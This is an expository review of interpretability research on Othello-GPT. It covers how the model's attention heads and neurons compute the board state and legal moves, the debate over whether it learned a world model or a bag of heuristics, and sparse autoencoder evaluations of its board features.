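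$$m_{t} = (-1)^k\, m_{t-k}$$

An attention head that reads the label from an even number of moves back should copy it unchanged, and one that reads from an odd number back should reverse it. But a head applies the same matrices to every move it attends to, so it cannot copy some labels and reverse others. If each head attends only to even distances or only to odd ones, it needs to do only one of the two.

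The same division applies to discs when players place them. A disc placed an odd number of moves before the latest one belongs to the player about to move, unless a later move has flipped it. Just by recording who played where, block 0 can therefore build something like Garg's no-flip board, which gets 81% of squares right.

Hazineh and colleagues classified all the heads in an eight-block model by what they attend to. Heads that follow one player make up about 62% of the heads in block 0, 75% in block 1, nearly all in blocks 2 and 3, and 87% in blocks 4 and 5. In the last two blocks the share drops to about a quarter, and many heads attend to the first or most recent moves instead. This fits the finding that blocking access to earlier moves from block 6 onwards barely affects the predictions. One-player heads also appear in a model with a single block.

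(The names of these heads are confusing. Hazineh and colleagues call a head "mine" if it follows the player about to move, while Nanda and colleagues use "my" for heads that follow the player who has just moved. Counting odd and even distances avoids the ambiguity.)

### Carrying colours forward

Recording who placed each disc is not enough to determine its current colour, because later moves can flip it. For his bachelor's thesis project, Jim Maar studied what the one-player heads copy after block 0, when the residual stream at earlier moves already contains a rough board. In *Exploring how OthelloGPT computes its world model* (2025), he proposed that they copy each disc's earlier colour, and called this the Previous Color Circuit.

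Two observations made the idea plausible. First, the attention patterns hardly depend on the game. Over 200 games, the variance of the attention weights averaged only 0.0007, so a head looks back by fixed distances and does not search for particular moves. Second, heads usually give less weight to more distant moves. Together these make attention behave roughly like a fixed weighted average, and the idea can be written as

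$$\text{owner}_t \approx \text{sign}\Big(\sum_{k \ge 1} (-1)^k\, w_k\, \hat{m}_{t-k}\Big)$$

where $\hat{m}_{t-k}$ is the label that the previous block encoded for the disc *k* moves earlier. The weight *w_k* is larger for recent moves and for moves that flipped the disc. A flip can count for more even though the attention pattern is fixed, because the stream also has a direction for "flipped by this move", and the heads convert this into a strong signal about ownership. When Maar compared what the heads read with what they write, this direction had the largest effect on the colour they wrote.

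Maar illustrates the circuit with a disc on D4. Counting moves from 0, Black flips D4 at move 16, and White flips it back at move 19. After block 0, the board encoded at move 18 wrongly shows D4 as white. At move 19, the heads in block 1 read several earlier moves, including move 16, where the stream correctly records that D4 had just turned black. This outweighs the error at move 18, and the heads write D4 as "mine", which means black because Black is about to move. That was correct before White's move. The MLP in the same block then accounts for White's flip and marks D4 as "theirs".

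The attention heads can correct mistakes as well as copy colours. Each new board draws on about ten earlier moves, so an error at one move need not spread to all later ones.

To test how much of the heads' behaviour this explains, Maar reduced the residual stream to its average and the directions for "mine", "theirs" and "flipped", then passed the result through the attention layers. Linear probes then read the colours of the discs from the output. Across 64,000 games, these readings agreed with those from the real attention output 81.8% of the time, compared with 76.8% with the "flipped" direction alone. With all three directions, agreement reached 97% for some combinations of block, move and square.

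These figures compare the simplified attention output with the real one, not with the true board, and two random labels would agree about half the time. The circuit captures a good part of what the heads do but misses a lot, and Maar calls it a rough approximation. The simplified stream left out any direction for newly placed discs, which may have lowered the scores. *Dictionary Learning Improves Patch-Free Circuit Discovery in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2024) used another method and similarly found that heads combine an earlier board with the current update, though only for particular inputs.

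The circuit would also explain why a single edit by Li and colleagues wore off within one block. They edited the stream only at the latest move, so heads in the next block could still copy the old colour from earlier moves.

### A direction for flipped discs

Nanda and colleagues found the "flipped" direction by training a linear probe to identify the discs flipped by the latest move. A move flips only a few discs, so a probe that always predicted "not flipped" would have high accuracy without detecting any flips. They therefore report the F1 score, which combines the share of flagged discs that had flipped with the share of flipped discs that the probe flagged. On a scale of 0 to 100, the score rose from 74.76 at the shallowest depth to 97.13 around block 5, then fell slightly.

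The network does not need information about which discs were just flipped to choose a legal move, since legality depends only on the current board. To test whether it uses this information anyway, Nanda and colleagues picked a disc that the latest move had flipped and subtracted the "flipped" direction for its square. If the network uses that direction, its predictions should then match a board on which the disc had kept its old colour. The average error was 0.486, compared with 1.686 without the edit.

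The edit removed about 71% of the error, while adding the "mine" or "theirs" direction removed about 96% in the earlier experiment. Part of the edit's effect may come from those ownership directions. A disc that has just flipped always belongs to the opponent of the player about to move, so the flip probe's direction could easily include some of the "theirs" direction. Maar removed this overlap before measuring how individual heads respond to flips. Repeating the edit with the overlap removed would show how much effect the "flipped" direction has by itself.

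Nanda and colleagues point out that flipped discs account for most of the difference between consecutive boards. Othello-GPT cannot apply these differences in a loop, but they call the flipped-disc direction a hint about the rest of the circuit. Maar's circuit suggests that this direction could mark which earlier colour later positions should use.

### One neuron's rule

The other note linked by Lin and colleagues, *How OthelloGPT computes if a cell is mine or yours*, traces how the model updated a single square, C4. Five moves after the opening move of one game, the board encoded after block 0 gave C4 roughly equal chances of being "mine" and "theirs". After block 1, the encoded board correctly showed C4 as "theirs". Nearly all of the change came from the MLP in block 1, where neuron L1N421 made the largest contribution.

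When L1N421 fires, it pushes B4, C4 and D4 towards "theirs". In this game it fired because the latest move was A4, at the top of the same column. Part of its input came from L0N260, the detector for A4. Over a set of 50 games, its behaviour fitted a simple rule:

$$\text{latest move is A4} \wedge \text{B4 occupied} \wedge \text{C4 occupied} \;\Rightarrow\; \text{B4, C4, D4 theirs}$$

The rule does not need to check D4, because D4 is one of the central squares and always holds a disc.

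This is only a guess at what A4 does to the column. A4 flips B4 and C4 only if both belong to the other player and the line ends in a disc of the player who took A4. The neuron checks neither condition. A4 might instead have flipped discs only along row A or a diagonal. But the rule can still be right when nothing in the column flips, because discs that already belonged to the player who took A4 are also "theirs".

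In 13 of the 50 games, at least one of B4 and C4 was not "theirs" after A4. In six of these, one of the two squares was empty, and L1N421 did not fire in any of the six. In the other seven, both squares were occupied but at least one was "mine", and the neuron still fired.

A second neuron, L0N377, prevents L1N421 from firing when B4 is empty. It fires when A4 is the latest move and B4 is not yet in the move list, and its negative signal to L1N421 outweighs the positive one from the A4 detector. If B4 has appeared, heads 0.1, 0.4 and 0.5 carry that information forward and keep L0N377 silent, so L1N421 can fire. L0N377 fired in exactly the five games in which A4 came before B4. L1N421 was also silent in a sixth game, where the empty square was C4, but the note does not trace how the network checks for that.

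The inputs to L1N421 in two games show the effect of this check. The numbers are contributions along the neuron's input direction, excluding its constant bias.

| Source | B4 and C4 occupied | B4 empty |
|---|---|---|
| Vectors for the move and its place | 1.00 | 1.16 |
| Attention in block 0 | 1.50 | 0.20 |
| MLP in block 0 | 1.12 | −0.58 |
| Attention in block 1 | −0.08 | −0.31 |
| Total | 3.54 | 0.48 |

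The MLP's contribution falls by 1.70, largely because of L0N377. But the direct contribution from block 0's attention also falls, by 1.30, so L0N377 may be only part of the gate. The two positions come from different stages of different games, so the comparison is not clean. A firmer test would be to switch off L0N377 and see whether L1N421 then fires with B4 empty.

Despite the misfires, the encoded board was eventually correct in all seven games. A label counts as settled here when the probe gives it a probability above 0.8. By that measure, the affected square was already correct after block 1 in one game, so other contributions must have outweighed L1N421 there. Later blocks corrected the other six, four by the end of block 3 and two by the end of block 4. In one of the slowest cases, B4 and C4 were both "mine", but the encoded board had them as "theirs" after block 2, was undecided after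 block 3, and was correct after block 4. The Previous Color Circuit could plausibly make this kind of correction, but nobody has traced these particular ones.

The signal from A4 through L1N421 accounts for only 20% to 25% of the change in C4's label in the original example. Two other neurons in block 1, L1N1845 and L1N865, together supply about another 30% of the MLP's contribution, and they also push several squares below A4 towards "theirs". Cao and colleagues (November 2026) cite this work as a circuit for the flanking rule, in which a neuron fires after a flanking move and flips the opponent's discs. This overstates what L1N421 does, because its activation does not depend on whether the column is flanked.

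### A theory of flips that failed

Maar tried to build a more general account from neurons with stricter rules. One of them, L1N1411, supplied the flip of D4 in the example above. Its weights suggest it fires when a player places a disc on F6, G7 or H8 and traps the opponent's discs on the diagonal between that square and C3, where the player already has a disc. Unlike L1N421, it seems to depend on the disc at the far end of the line.

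Maar hypothesized that many such neurons together compute the flips. Maar tested rules that each specified a square at the far end marked "theirs", a direction, and a number of discs to flip, from one to six. Over 10,000 games, Maar compared each neuron's average activation when a rule held and when it did not, and counted the neuron as following that rule if the difference exceeded 0.17. Many rules had a handful of matching neurons, which looked promising.

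Maar next kept only the neurons whose rules applied in a given position and set all others to their average activation. If the hypothesis was right, the remaining neurons should still have changed the "flipped" labels as the full network did. As a baseline, Maar set every neuron to its average. The selected neurons did no better than this baseline, except in later blocks, where so many neurons matched some rule that the experiment left much of the MLP intact.

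Maar takes this as mild evidence against the view that individual neurons follow interpretable rules, but warns that the code may contain a bug, since only the L1N1411 example was checked thoroughly. The threshold was also loose, so some of the selected neurons may have little to do with flips. *Automatically Finding Rule-Based Neurons in OthelloGPT* gives an example in which only two of the four neurons whose firing best matched "G2 was flipped" wrote that G2 was "theirs". The other two did something else with the information.

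L1N421 would not have fitted Maar's rules, because its own rule has no condition on the far end of the line and no fixed number of flipped discs, so the failure is not evidence against it. If most of the useful neurons are like this, a search for exact flipping rules would miss them, and removing them would destroy the result even though each one is only roughly right.

### Working from unfinished boards

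A comment on the post by Lin and colleagues gives a possible deeper reason why nobody has found a single component that computes flips. Suppose the network finishes its boards in block 4. Heads can read only what earlier blocks wrote, so the heads in block 4 read the unfinished boards that block 3 left at earlier moves. Heads can first read the finished boards in block 5, when the current board is already complete. Whatever the network uses to build the current board must therefore be, in the comment's words, "only partway computed".

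Which discs a move flips depends on who owned each disc beforehand, and that depends on earlier flips. A separate flip calculator would therefore need its own earlier outputs as inputs. This is a serious obstacle, because a component in block 3 cannot read block 3's output from the previous move.

The argument rules out a single component that handles every flip exactly by updating the previous finished board, but it allows similar components in several blocks, each extending the work of the last. The model also need not finish every board at the same depth. Maar found that after each block the encoded colours are very accurate up to some point in the game and less accurate after it. Early boards can thus be ready in time for the model to use them at later moves.

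Attention also makes the chain of updates shorter than the list of moves. To recover the colour of D4 at move 19, a head could look directly at the flip at move 16 without going through the boards in between. The number of blocks needed depends on how many flips build on one another, not simply on the number of moves. These chains can still be too long for eight blocks to follow exactly. One way round this limit is to use approximate rules that later blocks correct.

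The same commenter also considers finishing one part of the board before another, for example the top half before the bottom. This would waste capacity whenever play stayed in one region, and it's hard to see how it would work for lines that cross between halves. Another commenter thought it plausible that Othello-GPT's method is already close to the best its architecture allows.

A third commenter questioned whether a large number of local rules is different from an algorithm. A short program that checks every line on the board also runs as a long series of local checks. If a network did those checks in parallel, nobody looking at individual neurons would see the program. The test would be whether a short description could generate the whole set of rules. Lin and colleagues had not found one. Their best guess was that the network relies on a "bag of independent heuristics", though they could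 not exclude a single compact algorithm operating alongside them.

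## From the board to the legal moves

Finding the legal moves is the easier half of Othello-GPT's task because it requires no history. Given the labels of all 64 squares, a move's legality is an OR of ANDs, where each AND describes one bracket that would make the move legal. Lin and colleagues call such an arrangement a board pattern. L5N1393 responds to one of these patterns, "C1 empty, D2 theirs, E3 mine".

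### Pattern neurons

The number of patterns follows from the shape of the board. If there are ℓ_d(s) squares beyond square *s* in direction *d*, a bracket in that direction can trap anything from one disc to ℓ_d(s) − 1 discs. The number of patterns for the square is therefore

$$n(s) = \sum_{d} \max\big(0,\ \ell_d(s) - 1\big)$$

A corner has seven squares beyond it in each of three directions, which gives six patterns per direction and 18 in total. B2 has 15. Lin and colleagues give a range of 15 to 18 patterns per square and a total of 1,036. That total seems to include 19 patterns for each of the four central squares, where nobody can play. Without them, 960 remain.

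Lin and colleagues treated each MLP neuron as a yes-or-no classifier that is "on" when its activation exceeds a threshold. They looked for neurons that match a group of patterns that each make the same move legal. Across 60,000 positions, 610 neurons matched such a group with an F1 score above 0.99, meaning they had very few misses or false alarms.

Neurons of this kind in blocks 4 to 6 cover 75.2% of all patterns, and lowering the F1 threshold to 0.9 raises the coverage to 90.6%. If these percentages are out of 1,036 patterns, the neurons cover about 81% of the patterns that can matter in a game at the original threshold and about 98% at the lower one.

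A neuron could match a pattern without promoting the move, so Lin and colleagues also switched the neurons off. They found few pattern neurons in blocks 0 to 2. In blocks 3 to 6, switching one off lowered the probability of its move by 1.5 percentage points on average and raised that of every other square by 0.03. Probabilities add up to 1, so the lost 1.5 points have to be shared among the other 59 or so tokens, and the rise is therefore not separate evidence that the neurons are selective. The drop is small, perhaps because several neurons often respond to the same pattern or because another bracket also makes the move legal.

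Pattern neurons in block 7 instead suppress legal moves, since switching one off raises the probability of its move by 15 percentage points on average. Lin and colleagues suggest that this comes from training on random games, which rewards the model for giving every legal move the same probability.

To see why suppression might help, suppose that each bracket adds 2 to a move's score. A move with two brackets would then score 2 points more than a move with one, so the softmax would make it e², or about 7.4, times as likely. But a second bracket doesn't make a move more legal. The model has to compute an OR over brackets from their sum, and it could do this by lowering the scores of moves that earlier blocks have raised too much. If this is right, the neurons in block 7 should lower the scores of moves with several brackets the most.

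### How the legal moves emerge

The logit lens applies the model's unembedding to the residual stream after an earlier block to show which moves the model would predict if it stopped there. The table lists Nanda and colleagues' logit-lens results alongside the errors of their mine/theirs probes, assuming the probe figures start after block 0.

| After block | Top move illegal (%) | Squares misread by the probe (%) |
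|---|---|---|
| 0 | 21.5 | 9.1 |
| 1 | 15.2 | 5.2 |
| 2 | 11.2 | 2.8 |
| 3 | 7.9 | 1.7 |
| 4 | 4.9 | 1.0 |
| 5 | 1.5 | 0.6 |
| 6 | 0.4 | 0.4 |
| 7 | 0.1 | 0.5 |

Blocks 1 to 4 each remove between a quarter and two fifths of the remaining illegal top moves, and blocks 5 to 7 each remove about 70% or more. This is consistent with the earlier blocks mostly computing the board state and the later ones mostly applying the rule for legal moves. The two stages overlap, because after block 0 the top move is already legal nearly four times out of five, even though the encoded board still has about six wrong squares. The same unembedding applied to a random network picks an illegal move 85.6% of the time.

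Some of this early success probably comes from cruder cues than brackets. Lin and colleagues found that illegal moves next to an occupied square tend to score higher than other illegal moves. Every legal move is next to an occupied square, so adjacency is a reasonable first guess that later blocks can correct.

The move number is another cue to which moves are legal. Lin and colleagues found "clock neurons", such as L0N18, that respond mainly to how far the game has progressed, regardless of which moves were played. Corners and edges are rarely legal early in a game and often legal near the end, so a model could use the move number to adjust its predictions when its representation of the board is uncertain. Lin and colleagues found signs that these neurons take input from the vector for the move's place in the list, but did not establish how later parts of the model use them.

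Unexpectedly, the last MLP needs hardly anything directly from blocks 1 to 6 to produce legal moves, as long as block 7's attention heads still receive those blocks' output. Maar replaced the MLP's input with the sum of the residual stream after block 0 and the output of block 7's heads. On 1,024 games, the share of illegal top moves rose only from 0.007% to 0.061%. Blocking access to earlier moves this late in the model barely affects the predictions, so these heads probably copy most of what matters from the current position in the sequence.

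### A rule for every neuron

Lin and colleagues looked for neurons that matched patterns they had already defined. Singh, Wen and colleagues started from the neurons instead, in *Automatically Finding Rule-Based Neurons in OthelloGPT*. For each neuron, they trained a decision tree to predict the neuron's activation from a series of yes-or-no questions about a position. The questions could be about the label of any square, the latest move, or which discs that move had flipped. Each prediction used at most four questions, and the trees were trained on data from 6,000 games.

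They measured each tree's success by the share of variance it explains:

$$R^2 = 1 - \frac{\sum_i (a_i - \hat{a}_i)^2}{\sum_i (a_i - \bar{a})^2}$$

where *a_i* is the neuron's activation in position *i*, *â_i* is the tree's prediction, and *ā* is the average activation. In block 5, *R*² was above 0.7 for 913 of the 2,048 neurons, or 45%. Trees did better than weighted sums of a few board features, as one would expect if the neurons respond to combinations of conditions. Blocks 5 and 6 had the most neurons that fitted a rule well.

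The 45% figure may be too low because the trees are shallow. Checking a bracket around one disc takes three questions, and each further disc takes one more. A tree four questions deep therefore cannot fully check a bracket around three or more discs. Under the rules, 428 of the 960 usable patterns have brackets this long. But an *R*² of 0.7 leaves 30% of the variance unexplained, so some of the 913 neurons may do more than their rule describes.

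Singh and colleagues then replaced the well-described neurons with their trees, first in one block, then in several, and the model still predicted legal moves accurately. When they instead removed the same neurons or fixed them at their average activations, performance fell sharply, especially in blocks 5 and 6. They left out block 7 because simple rules did not describe it well and it seemed to be cleaning up the output, which fits the suppression that Lin and colleagues found there.

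Singh and colleagues also ran a finer test of whether individual rules were right. For each of the 60 playable squares, they chose two patterns that make a move there legal, one along a diagonal and one along a row or column. They randomly assigned one as the target and the other as the control, then used the trees to find the neurons that respond to the target. They set these neurons to zero in positions where only the target was present and in positions where only the control was present. If the rules are right, the move should lose much more probability in the positions with the target.

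| Effect on the move | Target, all squares | Control, all squares | Target, outer 48 | Control, outer 48 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average fall in score | 1.61 | 0.72 | 1.85 | 0.68 |
| Average fall in probability (points) | 5.7 | 3.1 | 6.2 | 3.1 |
| Below 10% of original probability (% of cases) | 28.7 | 9.4 | 34.4 | 7.9 |
| Below 1% of original probability (% of cases) | 5.8 | 1.5 | 7.7 | 0.8 |

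The effect is stronger for the target pattern, especially outside the middle 4-by-4 area. The paper's abstract describes it as roughly 5 to 10 times stronger, but this holds only for the strictest measures on the outer squares. The move's score on those squares falls 2.7 times as much. Even there, the move kept more than a tenth of its original probability in about two thirds of the target cases. Singh and colleagues infer that the model also predicts these moves in ways that their trees miss.

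### Legal moves before the board

If the model first computes the board and then applies the rule, the complete board should appear in the residual stream before the complete set of legal moves. To test this, Nanda and colleagues recorded, for each move number, the earliest block after which their probes classified all 64 squares correctly and the earliest block after which the logit lens ranked all *N* legal moves in the top *N*.

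From around move 30, the legal moves often came before a fully correct board, and this became more common as the game went on. The pattern remained when Nanda and colleagues required only 90% of the board to be correct, and when they required only the squares that make the legal moves legal. These looser tests matter because requiring all 64 squares is strict, since a mistake in a far corner may not affect any move.

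Near the very end of a game, there is an easy explanation. The model can identify the empty squares after block 0, and if all of them are legal, it needs nothing else. With *E* empty squares and *N* legal moves, a model that knew only which squares were empty would pick the right set by luck with probability

$$\binom{E}{N}^{-1}$$

With five empty squares and four legal moves, the chance of picking exactly the legal moves at random from the empty squares is one in five. With 30 empty squares and ten legal moves, it is about one in 30 million, so luck cannot explain the mid-game cases. Nanda and colleagues suggest that the model might combine "empty" with other simple features, such as whether a square is on the border or surrounded by the mover's own discs.

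The encoded board also becomes less accurate late in the game, and in a growing share of positions no block encodes it perfectly. Perhaps an accurate board matters less by then because a shortcut is enough to predict legal moves, or the model may have learned the shortcut because the board is hard to compute after so many flips. The timing fits both explanations.

But the model still depends on the board late in the game. Nanda and colleagues repeated their vector edits on 1,000 positions after move 30, and the edits cut the average error from 1.988 to 0.112. This reduction of about 94% was almost as large as in their test on games in general. They conclude that the model probably has several circuits for predicting moves. Alternatively, simple circuits in the early blocks could make a rough prediction, which later blocks refine using the board.

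The edits cannot rule out a shortcut that reads only part of the board. They changed the residual stream at every block, so a circuit that read a few squares in an early block would also have received the edited labels. Starting the edits only after the legal moves had first appeared would better test whether later blocks read the board state again.

### Recognizing a move that breaks the rules

The model's highest-probability move is almost never illegal, but sampling from its probabilities sometimes produces an illegal one. When Cao and colleagues generated 1,000 games by sampling, 885 contained only legal moves, a rate of roughly one illegal move in 475.

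Cao and colleagues also asked whether the model's activations differ after an illegal move. They took legal games and replaced one move with an illegal one, which went to an occupied square, an empty square where it trapped nothing, or a square that was legal only for the other player. They then applied linear probes to the residual stream after block 5, at the position of the replaced move.

A probe that distinguished only legal from illegal moves was right 89% of the time. Its AUROC was 0.94, so it scored a randomly chosen illegal move as more likely to be illegal than a randomly chosen legal one in 94% of comparisons. A second probe, which also classified the kind of violation, was right 77.6% of the time, compared with 25% for guessing. It did worst on occupied squares, even though that rule is the simplest to check, possibly because the square holds a disc after the move whether or not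 it was occupied before, so the resulting boards look alike.

The directions for the three violations point away from one another. Cao and colleagues say this is because a move cannot belong to two of the classes at once, but the way they calculated the directions would produce much of this anyway. They subtracted the average of the four classes' weight vectors from each vector, so the four results sum to zero, and vectors that sum to zero must on average point away from each other.

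Their other detector requires no labelled violations. It measures how far the activation *z* moves from one position in the list to the next, compares this with the usual distance at that stage of a legal game, and looks for a change around move *t*:

$$d_t = \lVert z_t - z_{t-1} \rVert, \qquad g_t = -\frac{d_t - \mu_t}{\sigma_t}$$

$$S_t = \sqrt{2}\,\big(\bar{g}_{\text{after}} - \bar{g}_{\text{before}}\big)$$

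Here μ_t and σ_t are the average and standard deviation over legal games. The "after" term averages *g* over the four steps from *t* onwards, and the "before" term averages it over the previous four. The score is high when the steps become unusually short from move *t* onwards. Its AUROC was about 0.68 for all illegal moves, 0.76 for moves to empty squares that trapped nothing, and 0.60 for moves to occupied squares. Measuring the steps in the features of a sparse autoencoder raised the overall AUROC to about 0.75. This result may be slightly too high because it came from the best of eight autoencoders compared on the same 500 games.

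The original game continued after each illegal move, so many later moves no longer fitted the board. Cao and colleagues controlled for this by comparing these games with ones in which they had swapped in a different legal move. The detector is still too noisy for practical use. At the threshold they chose, it flagged about 37% of the legal replacements, and it needs the next three moves before it can classify a move.

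The training games contain no illegal moves, so training did not reward a feature that detects them. The probes may instead pick up the incoherent internal state that results when the model updates its board representation with an impossible move. Cao and colleagues make no causal claim and leave it to future work to push the activations towards "illegal" and see what changes.

### Is it a bag of heuristics?

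Lin and colleagues concluded that Othello-GPT probably relies on many independent rules of thumb. Their clearest example is the neuron L1N421, which updates part of a column whether or not the latest move trapped anything there. Clock neurons and the higher scores for squares next to discs also look like rules of thumb. The encoded label of a square often swings back and forth over blocks 0 to 4, as if rules with conflicting results were added up. However, they used a single probe, trained after block 6, for all blocks, and applying it to earlier blocks could have caused some of the swings.

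They also note that the model still makes mistakes, whereas a short Othello program would not. Their hypothesis would explain these mistakes, but the model could also make them if it had learned an exact method imperfectly.

The pattern neurons are weaker evidence for the hypothesis than they first appear. Each one applies to a single square, but an MLP cannot slide one rule across the board, so even a perfect implementation would need separate neurons for separate squares. A commenter on *OthelloGPT learned a bag of heuristics* similarly argues that a general rule would still have to be checked once for every place it might apply. The full list of patterns can also be summarized by one short rule, the rule for a legal move. Neurons that match these patterns with F1 scores above 0.99 seem to implement that rule case by case.

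"Heuristic" better describes how the model computes the board, where the known rules are only roughly right. Even there the evidence is mixed, since Maar's failed flip-neuron experiment counts mildly against interpretable rules in individual neurons. The rules may be looser than the ones he tested, or the computation may be spread over many neurons in a way no list of rules captures. Short trees describe 55% of the neurons in block 5 poorly, which is consistent with the second explanation. Singh and colleagues favour a mixture of rule-like neurons and more distributed computation.

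Researchers also disagree about whether relying on a large collection of local rules counts against having a world model. Mitchell (2025), in *LLMs and World Models, Part 2*, accepts that the encoded board affects the predictions, and reports trying and failing, with collaborators, to disprove the linear-probe result. But Mitchell also expects a world model to be abstract and efficient to use. Mitchell argues that if Lin and colleagues are right, the model resembles Ptolemy's epicycles, which predicted the planets' positions by piling up special cases, more than it resembles an orrery (a mechanical model of the solar system). Such a collection of rules could not easily adapt to a 10-by-10 board, for example.

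Li, Viégas and Wattenberg, three of the authors of the original Othello-GPT paper, set a different standard in *What Does it Mean for a Neural Network to Learn a "World Model"?* (2025). They split a network into a first part, which turns the input into activations *z*, and a second part *f*₂, which turns *z* into the output. The network has a causal world model if a simple function *g* reads the state of the world from *z*, and that state predicts some aspect of the output:

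$$h(f_2(z)) \approx \varphi_2(g(z))$$

For Othello-GPT, *g* is the linear probe, φ₂ is the rule for legal moves, and *h* picks out the moves that the model treats as legal. To exclude trivial cases, Li, Viégas and Wattenberg also require that no equally simple function could read the state from the input or the output. The definition doesn't restrict how the first part computes *z*, so a large set of local rules would satisfy it as well as a compact algorithm would. They say that Othello-GPT has a world model and also uses "a variety of brittle heuristics". In such cases, they write, the world model explains only part of the network's behaviour. This fits the finding that, late in the game, legal moves appear in the network before the board does.

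The evidence is strong that Othello-GPT meets the definition by Li, Viégas and Wattenberg, which concerns what the model represents. The evidence is much weaker that it meets Mitchell's additional requirements, which concern how compact and adaptable the computation is. A stronger version of the criticism is wrong about Othello. Quanta Magazine's *‘World Models,’ an Old Idea in AI, Mount a Comeback* uses an Othello board as an example of the coherent representation that researchers look for in language models, and says that researchers have found only disconnected fragments. The rules that Othello-GPT uses to compute the board may be fragmentary, but its representation of the board is not, since linear probes read the whole board with about one wrong square in every four positions.

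The 10-by-10 board is also hard to use as a fair test, because Othello-GPT has no tokens for the extra squares. Unfamiliar situations on the ordinary board are more informative, and whatever rules the model uses still worked in two kinds of them. When its internal board state was edited to a position that no game can reach, its predictions were still almost entirely correct. Vafa, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model*, found that the model trained on synthetic games still produced nearly perfect games when some of its moves were replaced with other legal moves.

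The model's size may also matter. Lin and colleagues worry that Othello-GPT is far larger than its task requires, which gives it room to store many special cases. Mitchell similarly suspects that people form abstract models partly because their memory and energy are limited. Smaller networks might therefore learn something more compact, but the lack of shared rules between squares would still be a problem.

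Lin and colleagues propose studying the model's mistakes, which should cluster in rare situations if its rules are only approximate. Garg's results show one such cluster: illegal predictions were about 22 times as common after a pass as over all positions. But a model with an exact method for flips would make the same mistakes if it tracked passes poorly, so errors in games without passes are more useful to examine.

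## Finding board features without labels

A probe can detect only the features that a researcher has chosen to label. The first linear probes on Othello-GPT were trained to identify black and white discs, and they missed an encoding that probes trained on "mine" and "theirs" decoded almost perfectly. Researchers can try other labels for a board game until some work, but nobody has a complete list of labels for a language model, so they also want methods that find features from the activations alone.

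The sparse autoencoder is the best-known method for finding features without labels. Othello-GPT is a good model to test it on because probes and edits have already established much of what it should find, namely directions for "mine", "theirs" and "empty" on each square.

### How a sparse autoencoder works

A sparse autoencoder is a small network that learns to rebuild another network's activations from a few entries in a large dictionary. An encoder turns an activation *x* into a list of feature activations *f*, and a decoder turns these back into an approximation of *x*:

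$$f(x) = \text{ReLU}\big(W_e(x - b_d) + b_e\big), \qquad \hat{x} = W_d\, f(x) + b_d$$

The matrices *W_e* and *W_d* and the offsets *b_e* and *b_d* are learned. Each column of *W_d* is a direction of length 1 in the residual stream, so the approximation is a fixed offset plus a weighted sum of directions. For Othello-GPT, *x* has 512 numbers and *f* may have 1,024 or 8,192.

Training minimizes the average of

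$$\mathcal{L} = \lVert x - \hat{x} \rVert_2 + \lambda \sum_i f_i(x)$$

The first term penalizes poor reconstruction, and the second penalizes the total activation, which pushes most features to zero on any given input. λ sets the balance between the two. Without the second term, a dictionary with more than 512 entries could reconstruct the activations in countless ways, most of them meaningless. Researchers hope that the sparsest way uses the same features as the network. Training doesn't use the board state, so researchers compare the features with it only afterwards.

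### Nine features out of 180

An early test in 2024 had a discouraging result. The researchers trained their own copy of Othello-GPT, then trained linear probes late in the network for the three labels on all 64 squares. They scored each probe direction by its AUROC, for which 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. All the directions scored above 0.9 except the 12 for the four central squares, which left 180 features for an autoencoder to find.

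The researchers then trained a sparse autoencoder with 1,024 features. They counted a property as found if a single feature detected it with an AUROC above 0.9. Only nine properties passed, all of the form "this square is empty". The best feature for detecting a disc's owner reached 0.86, for a corner. These are easy cases, since a square is empty if its token has not appeared, and a corner disc never flips. Across ten autoencoders trained with different random seeds, the successes were again mostly near the centre and in the corners.

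The model had trained on only 640,000 games, and its error rate on legal moves was about 5%, compared with 0.01% for the original Othello-GPT. But another group got very similar results on the original, so the model's weakness is probably not the main reason for the low count. The design of the autoencoder mattered more. Its encoder and decoder shared their weights, and one commenter thought it needed 10 to 100 times as much training data. With separate weights and an earlier layer, the number of board features found rose from 9 to 33. The test is also strict, because a single feature has to identify each property by itself.

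### Scoring a whole dictionary

In *Measuring Progress in Dictionary Learning for Language Model Interpretability*, Karvonen, Wright and colleagues replaced this pass mark with two graded scores. They trained more than 500 autoencoders, each with 4,096 or 8,192 features, on the original Othello-GPT's residual stream after block 5.

Their first score, coverage, takes the best single feature for each property *g*, such as "D5 mine", and averages the F1 scores over the set of properties *G*:

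$$\text{Coverage} = \frac{1}{|G|} \sum_{g \in G} \max_i F_1(f_i;\, g)$$

A feature counts as "on" when it exceeds a chosen fraction of its maximum activation.

The second score, board reconstruction, measures how well the features together recover the board. Karvonen and colleagues used 1,000 games to find features that, when on, indicate a particular board property correctly at least 95% of the time. In another 1,000 games, they marked a property as true whenever any of its features was on, and calculated the F1 score of the resulting board. They did not score empty squares. The table gives the best results.

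| Method | Coverage | Board reconstruction |
|---|---|---|
| Autoencoder, random network | 0.27 | 0.08 |
| Autoencoder, trained network | 0.52 | 0.95 |
| Linear probe | 0.99 | 0.99 |

The autoencoder's two scores differ so much because a feature can be precise yet miss many of the positions it should detect. Suppose five features respond to five different arrangements of discs that all include "D5 mine", and each covers a different fifth of the positions where this is true. Each feature alone has an F1 score of 0.33, but together they identify the disc perfectly. Karvonen and colleagues give the same explanation for chess, where many features respond to arrangements of several pieces.

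The coverage score of 0.52 probably understates how good the single features are. Cao and colleagues, who used the same scoring suite, point out that the suite divides by 192 properties but scores only the 128 that concern discs, so coverage cannot exceed 0.667. The random network's score fits this explanation. A feature that is always on has perfect recall, and its precision equals the property's frequency, which averages about 0.265 for a disc of a given owner. That gives an F1 score of about 0.42, and two thirds of this is 0.28, close to the 0.27 in the table. If the trained network's score has the same ceiling, its best features have an average F1 score of about 0.78. The probe's 0.99 is above the ceiling, so it must be on a different scale.

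Karvonen and colleagues also proposed a new training method, *p*-annealing. The usual penalty grows with the strength of each activation, so it makes activations weaker than they should be for the best reconstruction. Counting the active features would avoid this, but gradient descent cannot work with a count directly. They therefore used the penalty

$$\lambda_s \sum_i f_i(x)^{p_s}$$

and lowered *p_s* from 1 to 0.2 during training, adjusting λ_s to keep the overall strength of the penalty steady. As *p_s* approaches zero, every active feature contributes about 1 and the sum approaches a count. Starting at a low value made training more likely to get stuck in a poor solution. The method improved coverage over the constant penalty. It roughly matched gated autoencoders, which decide separately whether a feature is on and how strongly, and which need 50% more computation per run.

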